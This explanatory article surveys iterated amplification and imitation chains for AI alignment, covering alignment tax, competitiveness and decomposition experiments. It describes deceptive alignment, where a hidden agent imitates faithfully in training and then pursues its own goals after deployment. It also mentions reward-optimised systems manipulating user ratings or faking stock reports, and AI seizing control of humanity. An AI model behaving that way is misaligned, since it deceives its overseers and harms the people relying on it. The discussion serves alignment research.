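# Can alignment by iterated amplification or imitation keep pace with direct training?

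## What is a chain of imitation or amplification?

A chain of imitation or amplification is a way of building a powerful AI system by training a series of systems, each of which teaches or oversees the next. The first system learns from people. Each later system learns from the one before it, usually after the developers have given that earlier system more time, more copies of itself or a human to work with. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The researcher Paul Christiano largely developed its best-known version, iterated amplification. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) introduced iterated amplification to a wider public, describing it as "in its very early stages" and reporting experiments only on toy problems.

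The alternative is direct training, which means building the strongest system available by any method, with no safety restriction on the objective or the teacher. A chain restricts these choices to allow more control over what each system learns from, but this could take too much time.

### Imitation, reinforcement, distillation

Imitation learning means training a model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, human or machine. Suppose a person steers a robot arm by remote control while it picks up cups, and the developers record each camera image with the command the person gave. Training adjusts the model until it assigns a high probability to the person's command when given a similar image. The procedure does not evaluate whether the command was good. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call the teacher the expert and the learner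 the apprentice.

Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards outputs that score well, whether or not any teacher would have produced them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a chess program that played against itself and received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It started with the rules of chess but no human games. After four hours of training on about 5,000 specialised chips, it outplayed Stockfish, a champion chess engine.

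Distillation is a form of imitation in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of another model, or of a larger and slower system, usually while using less compute to run. Anthony and colleagues applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. Their expert was a tree search that ran 10,000 simulations before every move, and their apprentice was a neural network that picks moves without lookahead. After training on 400,000 positions labelled with the search's output, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied.

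Amplification makes a system more capable by giving it more time, more copies or help with subquestions, without retraining it. When Anthony and colleagues used their Hex network to guide the tree search, the guided search beat the unguided one in 97% of games. By comparison, doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search produced a win rate of 56%. So an apprentice network that only matched its expert, the tree search, could be used to make a far better expert, which a new apprentice could then copy.

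### The loop

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, gives a compact notation for doing the same with a human in place of the tree search. Let H be a human and M a model. Amp(M) is the procedure in which H answers a question with access to M. H might split the question up, put the parts to copies of M, read what comes back and write the final answer. This is slow, because it takes a person and several calls to the model, but the result should be better than what M would have given alone. Imitative amplification is the following loop:

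1. Start with a model M, however weak.
2. Let H answer a batch of questions with M's help, and record the answers.
3. Train M to give those answers directly, without H and without the intermediate steps.
4. Make the newly trained M the assistant, and go back to step 2.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) includes a puzzle that shows how such a chain can make progress. A rule sends each of eight numbers to another: 1 goes to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 8, 8 to 4, 4 to 7, and 7 back to 1. The task is to find where four applications of the rule lead, starting from 1. H can look up the result of a single application. H's only strategy for more than one is to do half the steps, then do the other half from the number reached, with one extra look-up if the number of steps is odd.

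In the first round M answers at random, so H gets the four-step question wrong after asking M where two steps from 1 lead. But H can answer two-step and three-step questions without help, using a few look-ups (1 to 3, 3 to 6). Training on H's answers therefore produces a model, M₁, that answers two-step and three-step questions immediately.

In the second round H puts the same four-step question to the test again. Two steps from 1? M₁ answers 6. Two steps from 6? M₁ answers 5. H reports 5, which is correct. Training on answers of this kind produces M₂, which handles everything up to seven steps with no decomposition at all. Each further round doubles the reach, and five rounds cover all questions up to 63 steps, the longest in the original experiment. H's own job never gets any harder. (The experiment used up to 64 numbers and updated the model continuously instead of in separate rounds,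 but the mechanism is the same.)

Christiano and colleagues trained models on five such puzzles, and the models learned them almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. But a short program stood in for H, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up messy real problems this way, as the paper acknowledges.

The method is nevertheless meant for real problems, particularly those with no answer key, since it uses no outside score at any stage. The paper's example is a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. Nobody can wait ten years to find out which design was better and then train on the result, but H can ask copies of M to compare the costs, compare the usefulness and look for risks, and then weigh the replies. In an early round, comparing the costs may be too hard for M, so H has to break the question into construction, maintenance and disruption.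 A later M has learned from those worked answers and can compare the costs without H splitting up the question. Weighing the replies involves value judgements, such as how much risk to accept for how much convenience, and the hope is that M learns these from H along with the facts.

Suppose the first model is useless and H always consults two copies of the current model. M₁ then imitates one person working alone. M₂ imitates a person with two such assistants, or three people in all. M₃ imitates seven people, and the nth model imitates 2ⁿ − 1. If this continued forever with perfect imitation at every step, the result would be an unlimited tree of humans consulting humans, which Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In the notation above, HCH is a fixed point, HCH = Amp(HCH), so another round would not change a model that already equals HCH.

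Nobody could build HCH, since, as Hubinger notes, reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. It is useful in argument because it defines what the training is heading towards, and one can reason part by part about a tree of humans who follow agreed instructions. Such a tree isn't automatically safe. Hubinger allows that people in it might carry out a bad policy by accident or on purpose, so its safety depends heavily on which humans they are and what they have agreed to do. Whether the tree could also solve the hardest problems is a separate dispute.

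### The AlphaZero analogy

Board games are where this kind of loop has its most famous success. AlphaZero consists of a neural network with two outputs: p, a list of probabilities over possible moves, and v, an estimate of how the game will end. Before each move, a tree search explores continuations with p and v as its guides and returns an improved list of probabilities, π. When the game is over and its result z is known (+1, 0 or −1), training changes the network so as to reduce

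(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The first part pulls v towards the actual result. The second pulls p towards the moves that the search preferred. The network comes to predict the search's conclusions without searching, which makes the next search stronger, which gives the network something better to predict.

Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, drew the parallel using AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor. The network corresponds to M, tree search to Amp, and the training step to distillation. The parallel holds, though his account of the program is a little loose. fig, in *fig's shortform*, points out that AlphaGo Zero begins from random play, with search inside the training loop from the start, and doesn't use rollouts, the quick games to the end that earlier Go programs played to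 judge a position.

The analogy with AlphaGo Zero has a more serious weakness. The rules of Go determine a winner for every game, which gives training an objective standard however poor the early play. Christiano and colleagues themselves call the lack of such an external objective the key difference between their method and its game-playing relatives. If H combines subanswers in a subtly wrong way, there is no final score to reveal the mistake, and M will learn it. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, adds that people measure a Go program on a single axis, so the difference between capability and alignment never arises. An assistant that gives advice about the real world faces that difference all the time. Christiano accepted that tree search in pursuit of some simple real-world goal would not preserve alignment, but he hoped that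 letting a well-disposed system "think longer" would.

AlphaZero's developers also describe it as a reinforcement learner. It is good evidence that alternating search with imitation can build skill very quickly, but much weaker evidence about the same loop without the reward. Developers have also applied this game-playing method to language models. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) starts from the same alternation between an expert that plans and an apprentice that generalises the expert's improvements.

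### Simpler chains

The simplest chain has a single link, in which a model imitates humans directly. The model could run faster than a person and in many copies, so a faithful imitation of a good researcher would be very valuable even without amplification.

In another variant, each aligned AI trains the next. Humans train and check the first system, which then generates the examples its successor learns from. Christiano and colleagues did something similar within their training loop. To save human effort, they trained a second model to predict H's decisions and used it in place of H to generate most of the training data.

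The previous model can also help a human inspect the new one. In what Hubinger calls imitative amplification with intermittent oversight, this inspection happens every time the training target changes. The human looks for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour using transparency tools, which are meant to reveal what a network is computing, and inputs designed to provoke failures. Approval-based amplification moves further from imitation by training the model to earn the amplified overseer's approval, which reintroduces reinforcement learning.

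### Why accept a slower method?

All these schemes are attractive because they train the model towards behaviour people already trust. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for most things that matter nobody knows how to write one down, so developers use a proxy. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and normally goes along with real benefit. But a system optimised hard enough for satisfaction scores may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Harder optimisation makes this problem worse, whereas in imitation it only brings the model closer to the person it copies.

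Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, turn this into an argument about human extinction. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept everyone's death. An AI that seized such control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced imitation learner is by definition good at imitation, so it would very likely not do this. They argue that anyone who thinks otherwise needs to explain carefully how the training would go wrong.

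They then answer six such accounts, most of which describe a subroutine inside the imitator that takes over its behaviour. The hardest to dismiss is deceptive alignment, an objection that Hubinger helped to originate. Suppose training produces a network containing an agent with its own goals. The agent understands that it is running on a computer on Earth and that training will alter it if it fails to imitate well. It therefore imitates perfectly throughout training, so the network looks exactly like an honest imitator on the training data. Once the developers put the system to use, the agent, unchanged by training, pursues its own goals.

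Cohen and Hutter make two replies. The first is that training favours whatever helps predict human behaviour in the case at hand, and for that purpose the hidden agent does not need to believe that it persists beyond the next adjustment of the network or that its choices affect the outside world. The second is that training should gradually remove the agent. A deceptive network must contain a part that predicts what a human would do, since otherwise it could not imitate one. During training, the agent's only useful contribution is to approve that part's output every time, and a constant "yes" would do this equally well. Training keeps adjusting the network, and an agent whose only real options are to approve or not approve cannot steer those adjustments away from itself.

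They do not regard this as conclusive. The second reply depends on how the network is built, and they concede that designs which reuse the same weights in several places complicate it. The opening argument is also weaker than it looks, because no human has ever had the opportunity to take total control with superhuman means, so the record of human behaviour doesn't show what a faithful imitation would do with that opportunity. The argument also covers only the imitation of humans. After the first round of a chain, the target is a human assisted by many copies of a model, so the argument needs the further premise that this team deserves the same trust, and someone has to defend that premise at every link.

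The argument also does not cover the leading systems now in use. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learners that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive model, and they argue that this constraint is unreliable. A developer who wants the safety of imitation would have to give up the reinforcement learning or find a much better way to contain it.

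Keeping pace with direct training in a competitive field is hard because each round of a chain takes human time, extra calls to the model, another training run and perhaps an inspection. A rival who trains directly can spend the same resources on whatever works best. Informed guesses varied widely in the discussion beneath Christiano's 2017 post. One participant compared the time OpenAI would need to build a human-level agent by any means with the time it would need to build an aligned one if every distillation step had to be safe supervised learning. The participant gave a 5% chance that twice the time would be enough and a 30% chance that ten times would be. The same participant had earlier quoted Christiano's more hopeful estimate, from another 2017 post, of a chance "perhaps as high as 50%" that the basic strategy could eventually train benign agents at the state of the art. Neither person's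 estimate came from a measurement, and the two are not directly comparable because the participant was estimating delay and Christiano the quality of the finished system.

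## What would it take for such a chain to keep pace?

A chain could match its rivals on cost and still arrive too late, or arrive on time with a system too weak to matter. Researchers call the whole gap the alignment tax, meaning the extra time, money or lost capability that comes with building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, stresses that the tax can be developers' time, extra compute or weaker performance as well as money. The page says that nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system if the tax is zero, and that aligning a system removes all of its performance if the tax is at its maximum.

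In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike divides the tax into three kinds. A performance tax is a drop in the system's abilities. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, compute and payments to people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the wall-clock time it takes to get from a pretrained model to a version aligned enough to release.

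Recent papers use the term more narrowly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) starts with a pretrained language model, gives it safety training and compares its scores on general tasks before and after:

tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

If a model scored 70 before and 67 after, the tax would be 3 points. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts how hard a technique is to implement as part of the tax, because developers are more likely to adopt one that fits into their existing training pipeline. The paper's technique adds synthetic data to the pretraining mix, needs no new algorithm, and appears to have only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

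The before-and-after score doesn't work for a chain. To measure it, developers have to build the most capable model they can, then make it safe and test both versions. A chain restricts training from the first round, so its developers never have the unrestricted model. They have to compare their system with one that somebody else might have built with the same resources. A small drop in performance after safety training an existing model is therefore little evidence of how far a chain would fall behind.

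### The kinds of competitiveness

Hubinger divides competitiveness into two parts. Training competitiveness is whether a developer with a reasonable lead can use the training method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do the work people want advanced AI for.

STEM AI, one of Hubinger's eleven proposals, may pass the first test but fail the second. Its developers train an AI only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to check that it isn't modeling anything else. Machine learning had already made progress on theorem proving and protein folding by 2020, so the training might be affordable. But the AI would be useless for most other work. It couldn't help align its successor, because its safety depends on never modeling humans. Hubinger adds that this might not matter if people mainly want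 advanced AI for purposes such as curing diseases.

Another proposal, microscope AI, has a similar weakness. Developers train a model to predict some body of data, then study its internals and use what they learn to make better decisions themselves. The field trains predictors well, but because a person has to make every decision, the method suits a few important choices and not the millions of small ones for which hiring a human costs too much. Reinforcement learning in a realistic environment could have the opposite problem, producing a capable system but making training very expensive, particularly if the system has to gather its experience in the real world.

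Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, keeps performance as one kind of competitiveness and separates cost from timing. A system is cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run than its competitors. It is date-competitive if developers can build it as early as its competitors or not much later. Hubinger's training competitiveness covers most of both but leaves out the cost of running the finished system.

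These distinctions matter because the kind of competitiveness that counts most depends on how the future unfolds. *Three Kinds of Competitiveness* describes one future in which an AI that reaches a certain level improves so fast that its owners gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. A project loses there if its system takes 100 days longer to build, even if that system is twice as capable and half the price. In a second future, billions of AI agents gradually take over the economy across several decades. A delay hardly matters, and the designs with the best combination of price and performance spread. In a third, powerful factions compete for almost a decade, and the side with the cleverest AI advisers wins, more or less regardless of what they cost.

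In a self-described "hot take", Kokotajlo rated iterated amplification as decently date-competitive but weaker on cost and performance. On that rating, it does best in the first future and would struggle in the other two. For the first future, Kokotajlo assumes that it is capable enough to start the rapid improvement and that the leading project could attract enough investment to cover the extra cost.

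Christiano, replying to the post, preferred to treat cost and performance as a single quantity, the percentage of overhead a safe system carries, since a developer can usually trade one for the other. Kokotajlo answered that the rate of exchange varies too much for this. Doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter in the gradual takeover, but to a hundredth in the struggle between factions. A chain that produced cheap but slightly less clever systems could therefore do well in the first scenario and badly in the second.

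Imitative amplification passes Hubinger's two tests, competitive training and competitive performance, only if certain conditions hold. He expects imitation of human language, including images and video, to be efficient enough for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. Training could still be uncompetitive if the models are so opaque that they rarely pass the inspection between rounds. Competitive performance depends on whether people can always break a task they can't do into subtasks they can.

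### The unaligned benchmark

To measure any gap, Christiano compares a safe scheme with what he calls an unaligned benchmark, the system a rival could build by direct training with the same resources. He argues that the further the scheme falls short of this benchmark, the harder it becomes for anyone to resist using the unsafe system.

The benchmark he described in 2018 resembles AlphaZero without the rule book. Its developers train three components in parallel:

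- **A policy and a value function.** These choose actions with the help of tree search, as AlphaZero's network does.
- **A generative model.** It predicts what the system will observe after each action. In chess, the rules do this job.
- **A reward function.** It predicts how people would score a sequence of actions and the observations that follow. This replaces the win or loss at the end of a game.

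Suppose such a system manages the stock of a supermarket. The search evaluates thousands of plans. For each one, the generative model predicts what the stock reports and camera feeds would show, and the reward function estimates how much people would like what they saw. Christiano thinks a system of this kind with very powerful networks could plausibly outcompete humans by a wide margin, but that it would be unsafe. A plan that fakes the stock reports scores as well as one that fills the shelves, and a strong search will find plans that fake them. The networks may also learn goals that only coincided with high scores during training.

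Christiano hoped to build a safe counterpart nearly as good as the benchmark, and he gave three conditions for matching it. The first is that predictions learned by amplification are as good as those the benchmark learns directly. The benchmark's generative model trains on the raw record of what happened, so it can use any regularity in the data, whether or not a person could explain it. The safe version has to get equally good predictions from humans working with copies of a model.

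His second condition is that training for the worst case doesn't hurt average performance. A safe system must avoid catastrophic behaviour even on inputs that almost never occur, so developers might search for inputs that make it fail and train it on them. If this makes the network worse at ordinary work, the rival gains an advantage.

The last condition is small overhead. According to one reply to Kokotajlo, the goal for iterated amplification is an overhead of about 10%, in cost and performance together, which "may or may not be possible". In the reply's account, it might work because most of what a reinforcement learner has to learn is how to get things done in its environment, so an overseer that uses a lot of compute might need to judge only a minority of its attempts. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one judgement by the amplified overseer takes 20 times as much compute as the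 attempt it judges. Judging every attempt would add 2,000% to the compute used, and judging one in 200 would add 10%. Whether so few judgements would be enough was a big open question, according to the same reply. A further reply conceded that the best implementation of iterated amplification in 2020 was neither competitive nor able to stay aligned as it grew.

A chain that met all three conditions would still match only one kind of rival. Christiano's 2018 post *Prize for probable problems* offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. In it, he set a long-term goal of finding an aligned counterpart for every powerful AI technique. For the time being, he said, he was trying to compete only with AlphaZero-style systems and model-free reinforcement learning, which learns what to do without a model of its environment.

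One commenter found this too narrow, since a chain that matched those systems might still lose to a slightly less careful version of itself. Some designs break tasks into very small pieces so that no person sees enough of a hostile input to be misled by it. A rival could use larger pieces, accept the risk and probably get better results. Rivals have also changed since 2018, and the leading systems now start from a model that predicts human text and then add reinforcement learning, so direct training already includes a lot of imitation.

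### When losses compound

A small loss does limited harm if it occurs once, and a great deal if every successor inherits it. The following toy model is an illustration with invented numbers. Let amplification multiply a system's capability by a, and let distillation keep a fraction r of the result. In the same time, direct training multiplies the rival's capability by d. If both start level, then after n generations the chain stands at

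(ra/d)ⁿ

of its rival's capability. Suppose amplification and direct training are equally powerful, with a = d = 1.5, and distillation keeps 90%. The chain's capability then grows by a factor of 1.35 per generation and the rival's by 1.5. After five generations the chain has multiplied its starting capability by 4.5 and the rival by 7.6, which leaves the chain at 59%.

With a equal to d, the result depends only on r:

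| Fraction kept by each distillation | Chain relative to rival after 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |

At 90%, the chain needs about 6.8 generations to reach what its rival has after five. If a generation takes a year, the chain is 21 months behind at that point and falls further behind every year. A developer who begins one generation ahead, with 1.5 times the rival's capability, still loses the lead during the fourth generation. To keep up, amplification would have to multiply capability each generation by a factor about 11% larger than direct training's, to make up for what distillation loses.

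Unlike a loss of capability, a need for extra compute doesn't compound. Suppose the safe method needs twice as much compute for the same result, and the compute available to leading developers grows fivefold a year. The safe developer then has to wait until the available compute has doubled, which takes log 2 / log 5 of a year, or about five months. The delay would be about three weeks for a 10% overhead and about 17 months for a tenfold overhead. It stays the same even if the twofold overhead applies to every generation, because the developer's budget grows at the same rate as the rival's. A developer with a six-month lead could therefore accept a twofold overhead indefinitely, but a 10% loss of capability that compounds would eventually erase its lead.

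Losses may not compound in practice, because a later round of amplification might correct a mistake that an earlier distillation introduced. Also, r doesn't have to be below 1. Hubinger notes that a model could become stronger than the target it imitates by finding a more compact way to do the same thing, and he considers substantial compression of this kind necessary for training competitiveness. The Hex network that narrowly beat the search it had copied is a small example. Measurements on language models are a better guide than either, but they vary a good deal. Capability also isn't really a single number, so a chain might keep up in writing software while falling behind in chemistry.

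A more awkward problem is that d can rise to match ra, because a direct trainer can use amplification and distillation too, without the safety restrictions. If the chain's loop turned out to be the fastest way to build AI, a well-informed rival could copy it, skip the inspections and distil with whatever algorithm worked best. So ra could exceed d only until rivals copied the loop. After that, the chain could at best stay level, and only if its safety restrictions barely slowed it down.

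### Early estimates of the delay

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, proposed a minimum for the extra development time that aligned AI in general needs. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of human abilities.) He imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of success, while the other cuts every possible corner. He claimed that the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. It would therefore need at least three years if the careless project needed two, and at least twelve if the careless project needed ten.

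He supports this mostly with examples from other kinds of engineering. NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects, but at 100 times the usual cost per line. A space probe that can't be repaired after launch needs far more testing than a repairable machine. He also argued that a team that doesn't deeply understand its system can't know in advance which part will fail, so it has to strengthen every part. The Space Shuttle's builders, for example, didn't know that its rubber O-ring seals would be the weak point.

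These comparisons make some delay very plausible, but they don't establish its size. The engineers in them had a fairly clear idea of what a safe product would be, which alignment researchers lack, so the delay could be much larger. It could also be smaller if alignment work makes systems more useful as well as safer, as some developers have since reported.

The most detailed early estimate for amplification itself comes from Ofer, the participant who gave only a 5% chance that twice the time would be enough, writing beneath *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* after LessWrong republished it in January 2019. Another commenter, Wei Dai, had asked how uncompetitive aligned amplification agents would be. Ofer imagined that OpenAI, with a budget of $10 million a year and no other changes in the world, would need X years to build an AGI agent as fast as it could. Ofer then gave the probability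 that an aligned agent built by amplification would take at most a given multiple of X:

| Time limit | Ofer's chance of meeting it | Chance left over |
|---|---|---|
| No extra time | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| A tenth longer | 3% | 97% |
| A fifth longer | 3% | 97% |
| Half as long again | 4% | 96% |
| Twice as long | 5% | 95% |
| Five times as long | 10% | 90% |
| Ten times as long | 30% | 70% |
| A hundred times as long | 60% | 40% |

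The remaining 40% in the last row includes the possibility that the method never works. Ofer gave a 96% chance of missing the limit of 50% more time, and so was more confident than Yudkowsky needed to be that safety would take at least that much longer. If X were ten years, Ofer's estimate would give only a 30% chance of an aligned agent within a century.

The figures apply to a deliberately narrow version of the method, which allows only safe supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) in the distillation steps. The developers could improve the distillation procedure between rounds, but they couldn't replace it with a different kind of process, such as one that involves humans more closely. Ofer acknowledged that this was probably narrower than what Christiano had in mind and might exclude the most promising directions. He also noted that a broad enough definition of iterated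 amplification could include asking alignment researchers to think of something better. The table therefore gives a pessimistic estimate for one restricted design and doesn't cover every kind of chain.

Ofer focused on the distillation step, which Wei Dai had suggested making safe through adversarial training, formal verification and tools for inspecting networks. Ofer accepted that these could help, but doubted that a system built under such restrictions could match one whose makers searched freely for the best network. Ofer expected the same amplification loop to produce a stronger agent if its developers replaced the safe learning algorithm with the best unrestricted one. Wei Dai held a similar view on the general grounds that someone who optimises for efficiency alone will usually get more of it than someone who also optimises for safety.

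That argument is sound as far as it goes. A restricted search can't find anything better than the best result of an unrestricted one. But it could find something almost as good, and nothing in the general argument distinguishes a 1% gap from a hundredfold one. Ofer described the expectation of a large gap as a prior, and knew of no strong evidence in either direction. Wei Dai wondered whether to defer to people like Christiano, whose greater optimism rested on more detailed intuitions about how the method would work. (Christiano joined the thread to say that he gave about a 50% chance of being fine without any coordination between developers, a figure that covers more than amplification.)

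Christiano had argued elsewhere that working on the problem early would at least reveal how hard it is. Wei Dai doubted this too. A safety method may make little progress because safe and competitive AI is too hard, but also because the method is wrong, the researchers aren't good enough, or they started too soon. Optimists can always choose one of the last three explanations, and Wei Dai expected them to keep doing so until it was too late.

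## How much capability does amplification add?

In the toy model above, amplification multiplies capability by an assumed factor of 1.5 per generation. The real figure depends on whether many limited workers, each handling a small piece of a problem, can do what a single stronger mind does. If they can't, amplification adds little capability worth distilling, even if the distillation is accurate.

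### Can people always split a hard task?

The case for amplification starts from the claim that people can keep splitting hard tasks into easier ones until each piece is small enough for one worker. Companies and scientific fields already work roughly like this. Christiano and colleagues expect copies of a model to be easier to coordinate than employees, because the copies have no conflicting interests and can work one after another on a task that doesn't divide into parallel parts. They also argue that a small gain is enough. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the model still has something better than itself to imitate.

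A gain from amplification is not enough on its own to keep pace with direct training, because distillation can lose more than amplification adds. If amplification adds 10% and distillation keeps 90% of the result, each generation ends with 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 times the capability it started with, so capability slowly declines.

Hubinger suggests that some work may need a flash of insight that no tree of humans can reproduce from smaller steps. If people want advanced AI for that kind of work, imitative amplification won't be performance-competitive. The requirement that humans can split tasks into smaller steps is a little easier to meet than it sounds, because it applies only to the people who supply the training data, and developers can select and train them.

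In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky asked how any number of workers who each live for one day could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. The workers start the morning knowing arithmetic and are bright enough to understand algebra by the evening. He chose this method because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain it well enough for someone without calculus to engineer with it.

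Yudkowsky thought the workers could succeed only by carrying out the steps of a program that did the inventing. But then nobody in the tree would understand what the program was doing, so the workers' good intentions would have no influence on the result, and the tree would lose the safety that justified it. Longer lives for the workers would help, and he agreed that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things. The lives are limited to one day because developers can't collect enough examples if each one takes a person a month.

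Christiano replied that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers. He thought the disagreement was about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and he proposed finding simple tasks on which the two of them had different intuitions and running the experiment. He also agreed that amplification can't do better than letting the human think for an arbitrarily long time.

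### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues used five tasks, including the number puzzle described earlier. The other four were working out a variable defined through a long series of assignments, adding up a function over all inputs that match a pattern, finding which label belongs to a group of connected points, and finding the shortest route through a network.

The shortest-route task shows how a loop can improve without an external reward. To find the distance from x to y, H asks the model M for the first stop, asks for the distance from that stop to y, and adds one. To improve M's choice of first stop, H compares M's suggestion with another candidate, such as a random neighbour of x, by asking M how far each is from y and keeping the closer one. H can check whether two points are adjacent, but it never receives the true length of a longer route. M's estimates for short routes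 become reliable first, and H then uses them to correct M's choices on longer ones.

Amplification needed modestly more training steps than training directly on the correct answers. It also needed about twice as much computation per question, because each training target took three to ten calls to M and to the model that stood in for H. But it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task, while direct training needed tens of millions of examples with correct answers. Where an expert has to supply every example, that difference could easily outweigh the extra computation.

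Correct answers were the best training signal available in these experiments, so amplification could at best come close to matching direct training on them. Unlike direct training, amplification also requires M to learn to answer every kind of subquestion that H might ask, as well as the questions users care about. The developers have to choose a good mixture of the two.

Christiano and colleagues note that solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. They hope that M, which learns only from H's final answers, will find its own shortcuts instead of solving the pieces separately.

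### Trials with books and people

In 2021, OpenAI used recursive decomposition to summarise whole books. A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. The people who trained it could judge each summary without reading the whole book. About 5% of the final summaries matched the quality of human-written ones. This method suits books fairly well, because a good chapter summary usually contains what the book summary needs. It works less well for a detective novel, where a detail in the second chapter may seem unimportant until the last chapter.

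Ought (2018), a research organisation, studied a stricter version of the problem, asking whether workers who don't know the big picture can answer difficult questions by each handling a small piece. From September to November 2018 it ran a relay in which each programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes before handing the code and notes to someone new. The teams solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One programmer remembered opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the full ten minutes reading. The same programmer made the most progress when someone earlier had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

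Ought then moved from doing tasks in pieces to checking arguments in pieces. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) reported a trial in which each participant saw one step of an argument about a film review, but not the review or the other steps. Participants exposed some invalid arguments by finding an implausible step. But they disagreed so much about which steps were valid that the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. Wei Dai commented that the experiments did not seem very conclusive and that no further updates had followed. Ought later built Elicit, a research assistant that applies the same idea to reviewing scientific literature.

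The alignment researcher John Wentworth is pessimistic about the whole approach. He accepts that some work divides well, as on production lines and in competitive markets, but argues that people don't have a general ability to divide problems. An amplification chain has to split every subproblem that arises, so one that nobody can split may be enough to stop it.

He also expects a very large tree to select for the wrong messages. Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores the question and sends back an alarming claim, saying that the person at the top needs to hear it. Workers at each level decide what to pass on, so the claims that reach the top will be the ones people feel most compelled to repeat, whether or not they are true. This could happen even if every worker means well.

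Wei Dai, who was also sceptical of HCH, thought Wentworth relied too much on experience with human institutions. Economists usually trace the failures of organisations to members with different interests, and copies of one person wouldn't compete for credit. HCH also has unlimited free labour for coordination. Wentworth answered that assigning credit is hard mainly because it requires information about who contributed what, which shared goals don't supply. He had worked in start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of coordination problems.

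Other researchers objected that large organisations do things no individual can, so the return on extra people shrinks without reaching zero. They also considered Ought's small teams a weak test, because Ought had always expected to need much larger trees and automated splitting. That objection is fair, but it means the human trials provide no evidence for deep trees either.

### What a tree costs

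Suppose every worker sends b subquestions down the tree, and there are k levels below the person at the top. The number of workers is then

1 + b + b² + … + bᵏ = (bᵏ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1)

If each worker delegates five subquestions, and this continues for six levels below the first worker, one answer takes 19,531 workers. At 15 minutes each, that is about 4,900 hours of work. The answer can arrive much sooner than that because everyone on the same level can work at once, so the delay grows with the number of levels. But each further level multiplies the total work by about five. If every level improves the answer by the same amount, capability rises only with the logarithm of the total work.

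Distillation avoids most of this work. Once M has learned to imitate a tree of a given depth, one call to M replaces a whole branch. An example from a deeper tree then requires one person's answer plus five calls to M, however deep the tree. Suppose the developers collect 10,000 examples from people working alone and another 10,000 in each of six amplified rounds. They need 10,000 × (1 + 6 × 6) = 370,000 answers from people and models combined, of which 70,000 come from people. Collecting 10,000 examples from full trees would require 195 million answers, more than 500 times as many. This comparison assumes that M copies its teacher accurately in every round.

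Mistakes are another problem. If each worker is wrong once in 1,000 answers and any mistake ruins the result, a tree of 19,531 workers gets everything right about three times in a billion. Real trees would be less fragile because a worker can often spot a bad subanswer. But a deep tree still needs some way to correct errors as it goes.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took decomposition to an extreme on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading language models that each worked through the whole puzzle alone had high success rates only up to five or six disks.

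In the new system, each call to a model made one move. The model received the strategy, the previous move and the position of the disks, and it returned the next move and the new position. Several independent calls voted on every move until one answer was k votes ahead of all the others. If a call is right with probability p, and every wrong vote goes to the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability

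1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With an error rate of one in 1,000 and no voting, the system would make about 1,000 mistakes over the whole puzzle. If the winner needs a lead of two votes, the chance of a perfect run is about 35%, and with a lead of three it is 99.9%. The team required a lead of three and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. They also threw away badly formatted answers and very long ones, which were wrong far more often than short ones. The system made every move correctly.

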